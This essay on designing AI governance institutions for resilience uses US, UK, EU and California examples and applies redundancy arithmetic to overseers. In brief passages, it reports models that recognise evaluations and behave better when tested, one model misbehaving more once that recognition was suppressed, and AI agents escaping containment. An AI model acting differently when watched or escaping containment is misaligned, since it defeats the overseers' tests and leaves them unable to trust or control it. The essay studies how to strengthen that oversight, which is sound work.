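# Resilience and functional redundancy in the design of AI governance institutions

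## What resilience and redundancy mean for institutions that govern AI

AI governance is the work of setting rules for artificial intelligence, checking whether developers and users follow them, and acting when they do not. Regulators, testing institutes, courts, auditors, legislatures and international bodies share that work. This system's resilience is its ability to keep working when one of these institutions fails, and to restore what was lost. Redundancy means having more than one way to do a job, and it is the most familiar way to achieve resilience. Engineers, ecologists and scholars of public administration debated both ideas for decades before anyone applied them to AI.

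On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. The order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce ninety days to start requiring reports from companies building the most powerful models. The companies had to report their current and planned training runs, who held the model weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy), how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke a model into dangerous behaviour. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. Until Commerce set other thresholds, the reporting requirement for models covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

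The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that lets the president make demands on industry for national defence. Commerce began with a mandatory survey. On 9 September 2024, it proposed a rule to make the reporting regular, according to *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024), a post on the legal blog Inside Government Contracts.

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Donald Trump revoked the order. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it fifty-ninth of 78 items and gives no reason specific to AI. The revocation removed the instruction to demand reports but left the legal power to do so, which comes from the Defense Production Act. The new order also required two White House officials to review everything that agencies had done under the revoked orders, and to rescind, replace or amend it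 as appropriate.

Part of the arrangement returned sixteen months later. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that some tasks in an order Trump signed on 2 June 2026 resemble tasks in Biden's. This time companies take part voluntarily. They may give the government access to a new model for 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, but if a major developer declines, there is a gap in coverage. None of the tasks the Service lists concerns computing clusters.

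The government's testing institute, by contrast, outlasted the order but lost one of its public functions. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from the news site Transformer, reports that the center has kept testing frontier models throughout. But its responsibilities are not in statute, no one in government or at the companies has to act on its findings, and in June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments.

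It therefore helps to distinguish an *oversight body* from an *oversight function*. An oversight body is any institution that performs part of AI governance. An oversight function is a job that has to be done, no matter who does it, such as testing a model, receiving incident reports or ordering a withdrawal.

Oversight bodies have very different powers. Legislatures create duties and fund the bodies that enforce them. Regulators can give orders. Tony Rost of the Superintelligence Governance Institute writes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) that the US Food and Drug Administration can recall a medical device that contains AI, demand new labels or withdraw permission to sell it. Courts can rule only when a case reaches them, but their rulings are binding. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a proprietary program that estimates whether a defendant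 will reoffend, but forbade them to let it determine a sentence. Testing institutes measure and advise, and neither CAISI nor its much better funded British counterpart has direct regulatory powers. Auditors need a contract or a law to give them access to a company. International bodies have whatever powers states grant them, from nuclear-style treaty inspections to an agreement to share test results.

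### Two senses of resilience

A hypothetical country has two agencies that can test the same AI models. The Testing Office, in the commerce ministry, checks new models for three dangers: help with hacking, help with making biological weapons, and a tendency to escape human control. The Cyber Agency, in the defence ministry, checks only for hacking. Developers release twelve major models a year. The Office has enough staff to test all twelve, and the Agency has enough to test four.

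How resilient this arrangement is depends on a distinction that the Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling drew in 1973. He separated the speed with which an ecosystem returns to equilibrium after a disturbance, which he later called engineering resilience, from the amount of disturbance it can absorb while keeping its basic relationships intact, which he later called ecological resilience. The two can conflict. One of Holling's examples was the spruce budworm, an insect whose periodic outbreaks kill vast numbers of balsam firs in Canadian forests. The outbreaks make the populations fluctuate widely, but they also stop the fir from crowding out spruce and birch, and the mix of species persists partly because of them.

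Suppose the Testing Office loses a third of its staff to a hiring freeze. Its engineering resilience depends on how quickly it gets back to testing twelve models a year. Its ecological resilience depends on how much more disruption it could take before models were released without any testing. If the Office can refill its posts within six weeks but a minister can close it with a one-page letter, it has high engineering resilience and very low ecological resilience.

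For overseers of AI the ecological sense matters more. A return to normal is useful only if normal is still good enough, and an Office that reopens after a year with last year's tests may be of little use because the models have changed. Holling's idea needs one correction, though, because it applies to bad states as well as good ones, and a regulator that serves the industry it regulates can be extremely hard to dislodge. So the function has to persist, whichever institution performs it. If the Cyber Agency took over all of the Testing Office's tests, the country could abolish the Office without losing the function. Forbidding the Office's staff to tell anyone what they found would end the function even if the Office stayed open.

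Robustness is narrower than resilience: it is the capacity to carry on unchanged under a particular kind of stress. A statute that fixes the Office's duties and gives it a five-year budget makes it robust against a hostile minister, but not against a wave of resignations. Adaptability is the capacity of an institution to change what it does as the world changes, for instance by writing new tests once models start to act on their own as agents.

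Oversight needs to be both adaptable and durable, and these goals compete. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) compares the adaptation mechanisms in four governance frameworks. It records that Biden's executive order gave agencies wide discretion and that a president could modify or revoke it. This power allowed a form of adaptation, but it was also used to end the order. The European Union's AI Act is at the other end of the comparison, because it is hard to amend as a whole, though it has special procedures for changing certain key provisions.

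### What counts as a backup

Redundancy is either exact duplication, in which a second body has the same job, methods and access, or partial overlap, in which two bodies have different jobs with some tasks in common. Governments tend to regard both as waste, a view that the political scientist Martin Landau criticized in 1969.

Both imaginary agencies test for hacking. If the Office closed, those tests would continue, but tests for biological weapons and loss of control would stop. A second Testing Office with the same design would cover all three dangers, but it would also repeat the first one's mistakes. Rost points out that recent models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour. A model that detects the Office's test would also detect the same test at the second office.

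*Functional redundancy* is a term from ecology for several species doing the same job, such as pollinating flowers or breaking down dead wood, while differing in other respects. In a 1992 paper on ecological redundancy, Brian Walker urged conservationists to group species by what they do and to focus first on the jobs that very few species perform. In government, the term means that bodies with different structures can perform the same function.

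To take over another institution's work, an agency needs skill, legal authority and access. If the Cyber Agency hired two biologists, it would have the skill to test models for help with biological weapons, but it would still need the legal authority to do so and access to the unreleased model. If the developer gives access under a private agreement with the Office, the Agency cannot take over immediately, however good its biologists are. Access in the United States has worked in much this way. The Congressional Research Service describes agreements that let the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, see major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The agreements did not include every frontier company.

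A *single point of failure* is a component whose loss stops a function because nothing else can perform it. Even a small component can be one. For example, both agencies might learn about upcoming models from one register in the commerce ministry. If the register closes, neither agency knows what to ask for, and having two sets of testers no longer helps. Biden's reporting duty gave the US government this kind of information.

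*Graceful degradation* means that performance declines gradually as parts fail, instead of collapsing. With the Office gone, the Agency can still test four of the twelve models for hacking, and if it picks the four most capable, the country keeps much of the testing it most needs. But if the law recognises only the Office's certificate, closing the Office leaves no valid tests, even though the Agency still has the competent staff to test four models.

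### Overseers, products and societies

Much of the writing about AI and resilience concerns products or societies rather than the institutions that govern AI. A resilient AI product keeps working when a server fails or a user tries to trick it. A resilient society keeps its hospitals and power stations running through a cyberattack that AI has made easier. Neither shows whether anybody is still testing models. Biden's order provided for an advisory board to help improve "security, resilience, and incident response" where critical infrastructure uses AI, which is societal resilience. The order's own reporting duty depended on the next president's willingness to keep it.

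The three affect one another. A society that copes well with AI accidents can tolerate more gaps in oversight. A government that doubts its overseers has more reason to harden its power grid, but that spending does not give it a second testing agency.

### What writers on AI governance have proposed

The most usable proposal so far is the criterion of institutional resilience in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026), one of six conditions for any arrangement that would give an AI system a role in government. The arrangement must fail in bounded ways, and the rest of the system must be able to function if the new institution breaks down or people need to switch it off. Rost's account of the danger comes from James Scott's work on how centralised schemes end in catastrophe, and the remedy comes from Elinor Ostrom and the tradition of *polycentric governance*, in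 which several decision-making centres are formally independent of one another. An imagined superintelligent authority clearly fails the criterion because it would be a catastrophic single point of failure. Rost thinks better design could solve this, perhaps with several AI systems that check each other, but does not explain what would keep those systems from sharing a flaw.

Rost's real-world example is financial regulation, though it supports a slightly different lesson from the one Rost draws. Rost describes supervision before the 2008 crisis as fragmented between nations, with nobody watching the system as a whole, then calls the same arrangements "centralized, non-redundant". They can hardly have been both fragmented and centralised in the same respect, so the sensible reading is that the world had many supervisors but very little redundancy, because each watched its own banks and none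 could stand in for another. Rost's point about timing is more convincing. The reforms that followed added new layers, but the interests that had produced the fragile system also limited its repair, and the new Financial Stability Board got no power to enforce anything. This is a reason to design institutions to cope with failure before a crisis happens.

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost applies the criterion to existing institutions by asking whether an arrangement has structural redundancy, degrades gracefully and resists single points of failure. Rost grades six arrangements on a four-point scale, from strong to failing, and concedes that another analyst might disagree about borderline cases. This is a real improvement on a slogan because the question can be applied to any institution. However, it combines three properties into one grade, and Rost is generous about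 what counts as redundancy. Rost credits American oversight of sentencing software with redundancy because states decide separately and courts use several different tools. But if Ohio stopped checking its software, Wisconsin could not check it on Ohio's behalf. Separate jurisdictions usefully limit how far a failure spreads, but they do not back each other up. The appeal courts, which Rost also mentions, come closer to doing so because they can correct a lower body's wrong decisions.

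Other proposals start from complexity science, the study of systems whose interacting parts produce effects that nobody could predict from the parts alone. Kolt and colleagues argue that AI is such a system. New abilities appear abruptly as models grow, models learn from other models' output, and a defect in one widely used model can surface in every product that relies on it. They conclude that governments should be able to act early and at scale, keep revising their rules as information comes in, and sometimes act on incomplete evidence. They defend acting on incomplete evidence on the grounds that delay multiplies the damage when harm spreads from system to system, while the burden of extra safeguards often grows only linearly. For example, a lockdown works best before an epidemic has spread, when the evidence for it is also weakest.

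This is a good argument about when an overseer should act, but it assumes that an overseer exists. Kolt and colleagues borrow the principle of resilience from environmental policy but do not propose a second body for any function. They also describe how a power cut can bring down the internet and so cause further power cuts. The same reasoning would apply to agencies that rely on each other's data, but they do not discuss that case.

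In *Artificial intelligence, complexity, and systemic resilience in global governance* (*Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*), Ilcic, Fuentes and Lawler (2025) explicitly call for regulatory systems to include functional redundancy from the start, so that the whole survives when components fail. Their model is the small group whose members take on new roles under pressure. They suggest that institutions could do the same if they could process information in parallel, spread decisions across many bodies, and share an understanding of what is at stake. Shared understanding is necessary because the Cyber Agency can replace the Testing Office only if it learns that the Office has stopped working and agrees that this matters.

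Ilcic and colleagues do not say which function needs a backup, which body should provide it, or what *trigger*, a condition fixed in advance, would bring it into action. Much of their article concerns societal resilience, such as the use of AI in disaster response and disease surveillance. They also recommend modularity, the ability to add or remove parts of an institution as needed. Biden's order was one such part, and a later president removed it with one line in a list. Removing a part is harmless only if something else can do its job, so modularity without redundancy makes oversight easier to dismantle. The same objection applies to a similar white paper, *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, in which Paz (2025) wants policies to include rollback mechanisms from the outset and promises resilience without defining it.

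The complexity writers mostly ask for adaptability, but the duty that failed in January 2025 had too little to keep it in force. Polycentric governance, which Ilcic and colleagues favour, could help if its centres function independently, because several independent centres are harder to remove than one. They quote the 1961 definition by Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren, in which the centres are formally independent but whether they actually function independently is "an empirical question in particular cases". The Testing Office and the Cyber Agency, for example, answer to different ministers under different laws, but both are waiting for the same register.

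## Listing the functions of AI oversight and finding where one failure would stop them

The imaginary Testing Office and Cyber Agency relied on the same register of upcoming models. An organisation chart would not show this weakness, because the register does no testing. A designer can find it by listing the functions of oversight instead of the institutions, recording what each function needs, then crossing out those needs one at a time and noting which functions stop.

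Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the future*, divides possible AI governance institutions into coordinators, analysers, developers and investigators. These roles help a founder decide what a new institution is for, but they are too coarse for finding weak points. An investigator needs permission to enter, people who can test and somebody to report to, and can lose any of these separately. A list of eight functions is more useful:

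- Gaining access to a model, preferably before its release. In most countries this depends on the developer's consent. The EU's AI Act is an exception: under its timetable, from August 2026 the European Commission can demand access to general-purpose models and fine developers that refuse.
- Testing the model for dangerous abilities and behaviour.
- Receiving incident reports from companies and disclosures from whistleblowers.
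- Setting standards, including the threshold at which a model needs special care.
- Ordering restrictions, such as a delayed release or a withdrawal.
- Enforcing orders and standing rules, usually through fines or the courts.
- Responding to emergencies, for example when an AI agent breaks into other people's computers.
- Learning, which means turning incidents and test results into better tests and rules.

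Each function on the list has to be specific enough that somebody could notice it failing, such as "test every new frontier model for help with biological weapons before release" rather than "AI safety".

Next to each function, the designer writes who performs it, on what legal basis, with whose money, staff and data, and who could take over. For incident reporting in California, the legal basis is SB 53. Since 1 January 2026, this state law has required developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state pays for the office and its staff, but the data come from the companies whose conduct is in question. SB 53 partly makes up for this by protecting employees who report catastrophic risks, and a federal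 bill introduced in 2025 would protect AI whistleblowers nationally.

The last column, which lists who could take over each function, is nearly empty. After AI agents escaped containment in a series of incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research group LawAI called for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate and a defined government response, because voluntary reports had proved insufficient. No federal body adequately handles any of these three functions.

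### How an oversight body fails

Repeal, which ended Biden's reporting duty, is the easiest failure to see because it happens on a specific date. Ministers can redirect or close the British AI Security Institute without asking Parliament, because it has no statute of its own and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government promised in 2024 to put the institute on a statutory footing but had introduced no bill by the end of 2025.

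A government can also keep an institution and change its mandate. In February 2025 British ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The American centre, CAISI, has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others expect that being closer to the president will bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

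The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gets only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the government hired one and fired them within days. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. Arvind Raman, who runs the center's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), became acting director, and the center still had no permanent director in November.

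A statute would protect the center from some of this and make it harder to abolish. But it would not by itself give the center more capacity, and it would make the center easier to overload. In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill to write the center into law and authorise $20 million a year until 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum insufficient for the center's many duties and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

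The best-documented case of overload comes from software security. In February 2024 NIST fell far behind in analysing entries in its public database of software flaws, partly because submissions had risen. That May the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began adding some of the missing analysis. CISA could do this because the entries were public. An agency trying to do the same for unreleased AI models would first need the developers to give it access.

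The AI Act gave the EU's 27 member states until 2 August 2025 to name the national authorities that enforce much of it, and to report whether those authorities had enough money and people. Many missed the deadline, including Germany, the largest. The staffing requirement is demanding because each authority needs permanent staff who between them understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and product safety. In November 2025 the Commission cited the late appointments, among other delays, when it proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems by a year or more. The Commission is only a partial backup for the national authorities. If a country has nobody to inspect a hiring tool, the Commission can take the country to court, but it generally cannot inspect the tool in the country's place.

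Capture by industry is harder to document. Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the June 2026 order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). A leaked draft would have given the government 90 days to review a model (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*); the signed order allows up to 30. This is evidence of successful lobbying over a rule. Capture in the strict sense means that reviewers come to serve the companies they review, and an outsider would need to see how they decide real cases to show that.

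Companies can also refuse access. At a summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should test their models before release. Six months later, Politico reported that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had not yet given the British institute access before release. The institute had money and capable staff but no legal power to require access. Later in 2024, it tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, with the companies' consent.

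Deception by the system under test is the hardest failure to spot, because the overseer's budget, staff and legal powers can all look adequate. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests and sometimes said so. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, so some of its good behaviour depended on recognising the test.

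### Testing before release in the United States, December 2026

Several American arrangements seem to provide for testing frontier models before release. The main one, an order of 2 June 2026 published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary framework for developers. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", which developers can volunteer for a 30-day review. The three agencies must consult NIST, but the order does not mention NIST's testing center.

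Under two clauses at the end of the order, both standard in executive orders, the work depends on Congress providing money, and nobody gains a right they can enforce against the government. If the agencies stopped testing, nobody could use the order to make a court restart it.

The White House finished the framework in August but has not published it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. Various officials carry out the review instead of a single office. The advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing to obtain the document (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*), and Semafor reports industry concern that companies left out of the briefings may not volunteer for a process they know little about. *NSA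 wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director would not name the companies taking part. The secrecy makes the system less resilient as well as less accountable, because an agency cannot prepare to take over a procedure it has never seen.

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable. In practice the public lost all access, presumably because Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones. The models returned on 1 July (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes the view that the action was arbitrary and continued a long feud between the administration and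 Anthropic. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, allows that the action may have been legitimate but objects to a president having such power without disclosure rules or court review.

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same general threshold as Biden's order. A large developer must publish a summary of its own assessment of catastrophic risks by the time it releases such a model. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law gives California no power to test a model or delay its release, and a draft federal bill would displace many state AI laws.

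Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord in September 2026, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In December they agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month, and to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The administration is considering making the Accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, but as of November it had not explained how it would monitor compliance.

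The table applies the procedure to these arrangements. It also includes a NIST programme with a confusingly similar purpose, the AI Technology Evaluation, which Kelley (2026) describes in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*.

| Who performs it | Job before a release | Legal basis | Money, staff and data | Real replacement or look-alike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA and partner agencies | Test closed models for hacking ability; decide which models the framework covers | Executive order; voluntary for developers | Federal money and staff; access by consent | Real, but only for CAISSI's hacking tests |
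| CAISSI | Test for hacking, biological and chemical dangers | Agreements with developers; no statute of its own | $10 million a year; acting director; access by consent | Real for the NSA's hacking tests, but cannot decide which models the framework covers |
| Commerce Department, through export controls | Restrict who may use a model | Export-control law | Federal money and staff; needs somebody else's evidence of danger | Look-alike: restricts but does not test |
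| California, under SB 53 | Make developers publish their own risk assessments | State statute | State money and staff; developers' data | Look-alike: discloses but does not test |
| Auditors under the Accord | Monitor safety at the company that hires them | Voluntary pledge and a private contract | Company's money and data; auditors due by 31 December | Look-alike for now; a possible replacement at one company if its contract covers testing |
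| NIST's AI Technology Evaluation | Grade performance in selected areas | NIST's general powers | Federal money and staff; exclusive test data | Look-alike: performance is not danger |

Only the NSA and CAISSI could replace each other, and only in testing models for hacking ability. If Commerce closed CAISSI, the NSA could still run those tests, but nobody else in the table is assigned to test whether models can help with biological weapons, since the June order's benchmark covers only cyber abilities. If the NSA withdrew, CAISSI could test for hacking, but nobody could add a model to the framework until the president assigned that decision to someone else.

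Without the developers' consent, neither tester can work. Much of that consent may rest on the threat of export controls. Two weeks after Commerce acted against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Axios reported in July that the administration had approved a broad launch. Conner takes this as evidence that the framework is voluntary in name only. If so, the framework's hold on developers is fragile. The legal site Just Security notes that the June order invokes no statutory authority and expects courts to block any permitting scheme without such authority. Export controls do have a statute behind them, but a ruling that Commerce had misused it could weaken both the NSA's and CAISI's access, even though neither agency would be a party to the case.

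Open models need a separate table because they reverse the pattern. Once a developer publishes the weights, anybody can download and test the model, as CAISI did with China's DeepSeek in 2025, but nobody can withdraw every copy. Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that export controls can still work after publication, though only at the right chokepoints. The voluntary framework offers little help with Chinese open models. A source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in Washington's "good graces", which China does not care about.

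### Counting capacities instead of organisations

Counting organisations is the usual mistake in judging such a system, because many of them cannot replace one another. In the American system, the Accord promises six internal teams, six board committees and, if no two companies share one, six auditors, or eighteen bodies in all. There is also a White House task force under the director of national intelligence, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026), but its job is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which does not replace testing a model. Meta's auditor cannot examine OpenAI's model, so the Accord supplies only three bodies for any one model, and all three depend on the same company.

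It is better to count capacities to act. Each is a named body that could do a named job by a named date with the skill, legal authority and access it already has. The date matters because the government may have only 30 days with a model, and an agency that needs six months to hire biologists is not a backup for that release. By this count, the table contains two government capacities to test a closed model for hacking ability before release, one to test it for biological dangers, and one to force its withdrawal. It contains none to make an unwilling developer hand over a model for testing.

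Counting organisations can also miss some oversight capacity, because some useful bodies do not look like AI overseers. Few people would list the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons, as an AI regulator, but it has worked with Anthropic since 2024 to assess the company's models for nuclear risks.

The completed table also makes it easier to judge proposals for new overseers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the June order for letting the NSA both set the threshold for covered models and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's security centre and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors. These centres already have secure facilities, technical staff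 and government contracts, and they do not depend on developers' money. They lack an official role and access to the models, but a government could arrange both faster than it could build a new agency. The proposal is a sound check on the NSA's judgement but less useful as a backup. The federation recommends these centres for their experience in AI and cybersecurity, so they would become a third group testing for hacking, while the biological tests would still depend on a single group.

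## Calculating what a second or third overseer adds

The United States has two agencies that can test closed models for hacking ability. Part of the second agency's value can be calculated using arithmetic that Martin Landau brought into the study of government in 1969. His article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, opens with a pilot who landed an airliner safely despite a faulty rudder by relying on other features of the aircraft. Landau concluded that airliners are reliable because they are so redundant, and he argued that government could become more reliable in the same way.

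This contradicted the usual advice to give each job to a single office. *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a post on military procurement by Acquisition Talk, quotes Landau's objection that such an organisation works only if its units are "perfectly reliable". Doran finds in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* (2011) that most scholars still want as little overlap as possible, and cites a government audit that counted 82 federal programmes to improve teacher quality.

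Landau also thought that an organisation without redundancy cannot find its own mistakes. In a passage that appears in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he recommends running competing strategies side by side, because a single plan leaves nothing to compare the results with. The blog gives the example of rocket launches, for which the Pentagon was paying an average of more than $400 million each. It learned that this was too much only when SpaceX offered launches for under $100 million.

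The mathematics came from John von Neumann, who wanted to know how a computing machine could be more reliable than its parts. The basic method in his *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952) is to feed the same data into three identical machines and accept the answer that at least two give. A more elaborate version replaces each wire with a large bundle of wires. In one example, enlarging the bundles by 25%, to 17,500 wires, made the machine 1,600 times more reliable. Landau concluded that steady additions of redundancy multiply reliability, so the cost "may then be quite manageable", but von Neumann judged bundles of that size impractical with the technology of the time. Landau's optimism is easier to defend for a government, which would be adding a second or third agency rather than thousands.

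### Backups and chains

Suppose that two overseers each fail at some job with probability *p*, and that their failures are independent, meaning that the second is no more likely to fail when the first has failed than when the first has succeeded. The first fails in a fraction *p* of cases, and the second fails in a fraction *p* of those, so both fail with probability *p* × *p*. With *n* independent overseers, the probability that all of them fail is *p*ⁿ.

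The political scientist Jonathan Bendor illustrated the calculation with car brakes, in an example quoted by the website Farnam Street. If each brake circuit fails one time in ten, two independent circuits will both fail one time in a hundred, and three will all fail one time in a thousand.

Each extra overseer cuts the remaining failures by the same proportion, so the absolute gain shrinks quickly. If a country's only testing agency misses 100 of every 1,000 dangerous models, a second agency catches 90 of those, a third catches nine more, and a fourth catches about one.

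The same figures support Landau's point about finding mistakes. When two agencies review a dangerous model, at least one misses the danger 19% of the time. Only one misses it 18% of the time, and the disagreement then shows that one of them is wrong. A single agency that misses 10% of dangerous models has no such disagreement to alert it to its mistakes.

A second agency brings the full gain only if it can do the whole job. *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, an article on military planning by Blanken and Lepore, distinguishes "true redundancy" from "expanded capacity" and from missions that merely overlap. The imaginary Cyber Agency can test four of the twelve models that come out each year. If it and the Testing Office each miss 10% of the models that can help with hacking, their combined miss rate is 1% for the four models that both test and 10% for the eight that only the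 Testing Office tests. The average is 7%, a much smaller improvement than the drop to 1% that the formula seems to imply.

A chain of steps, by contrast, succeeds only if every step does. If each of *n* independent steps fails with probability *p*, the chain succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Acquisition Talk gives the example of a production process with 100 steps, each of which works 99% of the time. The whole process succeeds only 36.6% of the time.

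Oversight depends partly on a series of steps that must all succeed. To stop a dangerous model, a government has to learn that it exists, gain access to it, test it correctly, order a restriction and enforce the order. If each of these five steps works 90% of the time, the government stops 59% of dangerous models. The table shows what it could gain by adding backups that each work 90% of the time.

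| Arrangement | Dangerous models stopped |
|---|---|
| One body for each of the five steps | 59% |
| A second tester, with no other backups | 65% |
| Two complete chains that never share work | 83% |
| A backup for every step, able to take over from either body at the step before | 95% |

The second tester adds only six percentage points because the other four steps still have no backup. Two complete chains do much better, but both can still fail at different steps, for instance if one agency cannot get access and the other cannot enforce its order. When agencies can take over each other's work midway, the government fails only if both agencies fail at the same step. The government therefore gains a lot by letting one agency act on another's test results, even without creating a new agency.

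Von Neumann noticed that no machine can be more reliable than its last part, since nothing comes afterwards to correct that part's errors. If three excellent testers can only advise a minister who fails to act on 5% of justified warnings, at least 5% of dangerous models will get through, however many testers the government adds.

### Two ways to be wrong

Overseers have to be judged on their *false alarms*, meaning the safe systems they block, as well as their misses. An agency that blocked every model would never miss a dangerous one, but it would also keep every safe one off the market.

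Heimann's *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (1993) extended Landau's theory to cover both kinds of error and applied it to NASA, whose space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. When NASA reviews a launch, it can wrongly let an unsafe shuttle fly or wrongly keep a safe one on the ground. If several reviewers must all approve, they form a *serial* structure, which makes unsafe launches rarer but needless delays more common. If any one reviewer's approval is enough, the structure is *parallel*, and the effects are reversed.

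Whether a structure is serial or parallel depends on the decision. Three agencies that can each veto a model's release are in series for releasing it, because all three have to agree, but in parallel for blocking it, because any one can do so. The advice to add redundancy is therefore incomplete, because a designer also has to decide whether to make it easier to stop something or to let it proceed.

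*The Arrogance of Optimism* (Landau and Chisholm, 1988) describes how NASA's approach changed. During the Apollo programme of the 1960s, a special unit outside the normal chain of command reviewed every critical decision, including launches. For the shuttle, NASA's top priority was keeping to its budget, and it cut back on testing and parallel development. On the evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, warned that the rubber seals known as O-rings might fail and asked for a postponement. A NASA official objected, and the warning never reached the person who made the final decision.

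Landau and Chisholm go too far in concluding that the pursuit of efficiency "virtually guaranteed" the loss of Challenger. The case does show that a reviewer whose objections don't reach the person who decides is not a working part of a serial structure. But it cannot show how much another reviewer would have reduced the risk, because NASA had also changed its spacecraft, budget and schedule since Apollo. Apollo's checks also did not prevent a fire in 1967 that killed three astronauts.

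Another explanation comes from within NASA. In *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, Jones argues that managers stopped calculating risks during Apollo because the estimates were so alarming, and that the shuttle's designers therefore accepted dangers whose size they did not know. The two accounts are compatible but suggest different remedies, since a new reviewer is of limited use if nobody has calculated the risk that the reviewer is supposed to judge.

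NASA's earlier shuttle flights also show why organisations can become more likely to miss real dangers over time. Inspectors had found erosion on O-rings after previous launches, but those shuttles had returned safely. Each safe return made the warnings look like false alarms, while everyone could see the drawbacks of a delay. The developers and overseers of a dangerous model could be misled in the same way if it did no visible harm in its first months.

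The opposite error, a false alarm, can also do harm. In a later book, Heimann compared NASA with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), looking especially at the FDA's handling of new AIDS therapies. Patients can die waiting for a drug that works, so a drug regulator cannot assume that blocking is always the cautious choice.

### Three overseers, three voting rules

Suppose three independent agencies examine every new model. Each misses 10% of the dangerous ones and wrongly objects to 5% of the safe ones. The results depend heavily on how many objections it takes to block a release.

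| Rule for blocking a model | Dangerous models missed | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One agency acting alone | 10% | 5% |
| Any one of three may block | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Two of three must agree to block | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All three must agree to block | 27.1% | 0.01% |

If any one agency may block a model, a dangerous model gets through only when all three miss it, with probability 0.1³, or 0.1%. The agencies also block 14.3% of safe models, because the probability that none of the three objects to a safe model is 0.95³, or 85.7%.

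If all three agencies must agree to block a model, they stop a dangerous one only 0.9³, or 72.9%, of the time, because a single miss lets it through. They block a safe model only if all three make the same mistake, which has a probability of 0.05³, or one in 8,000.

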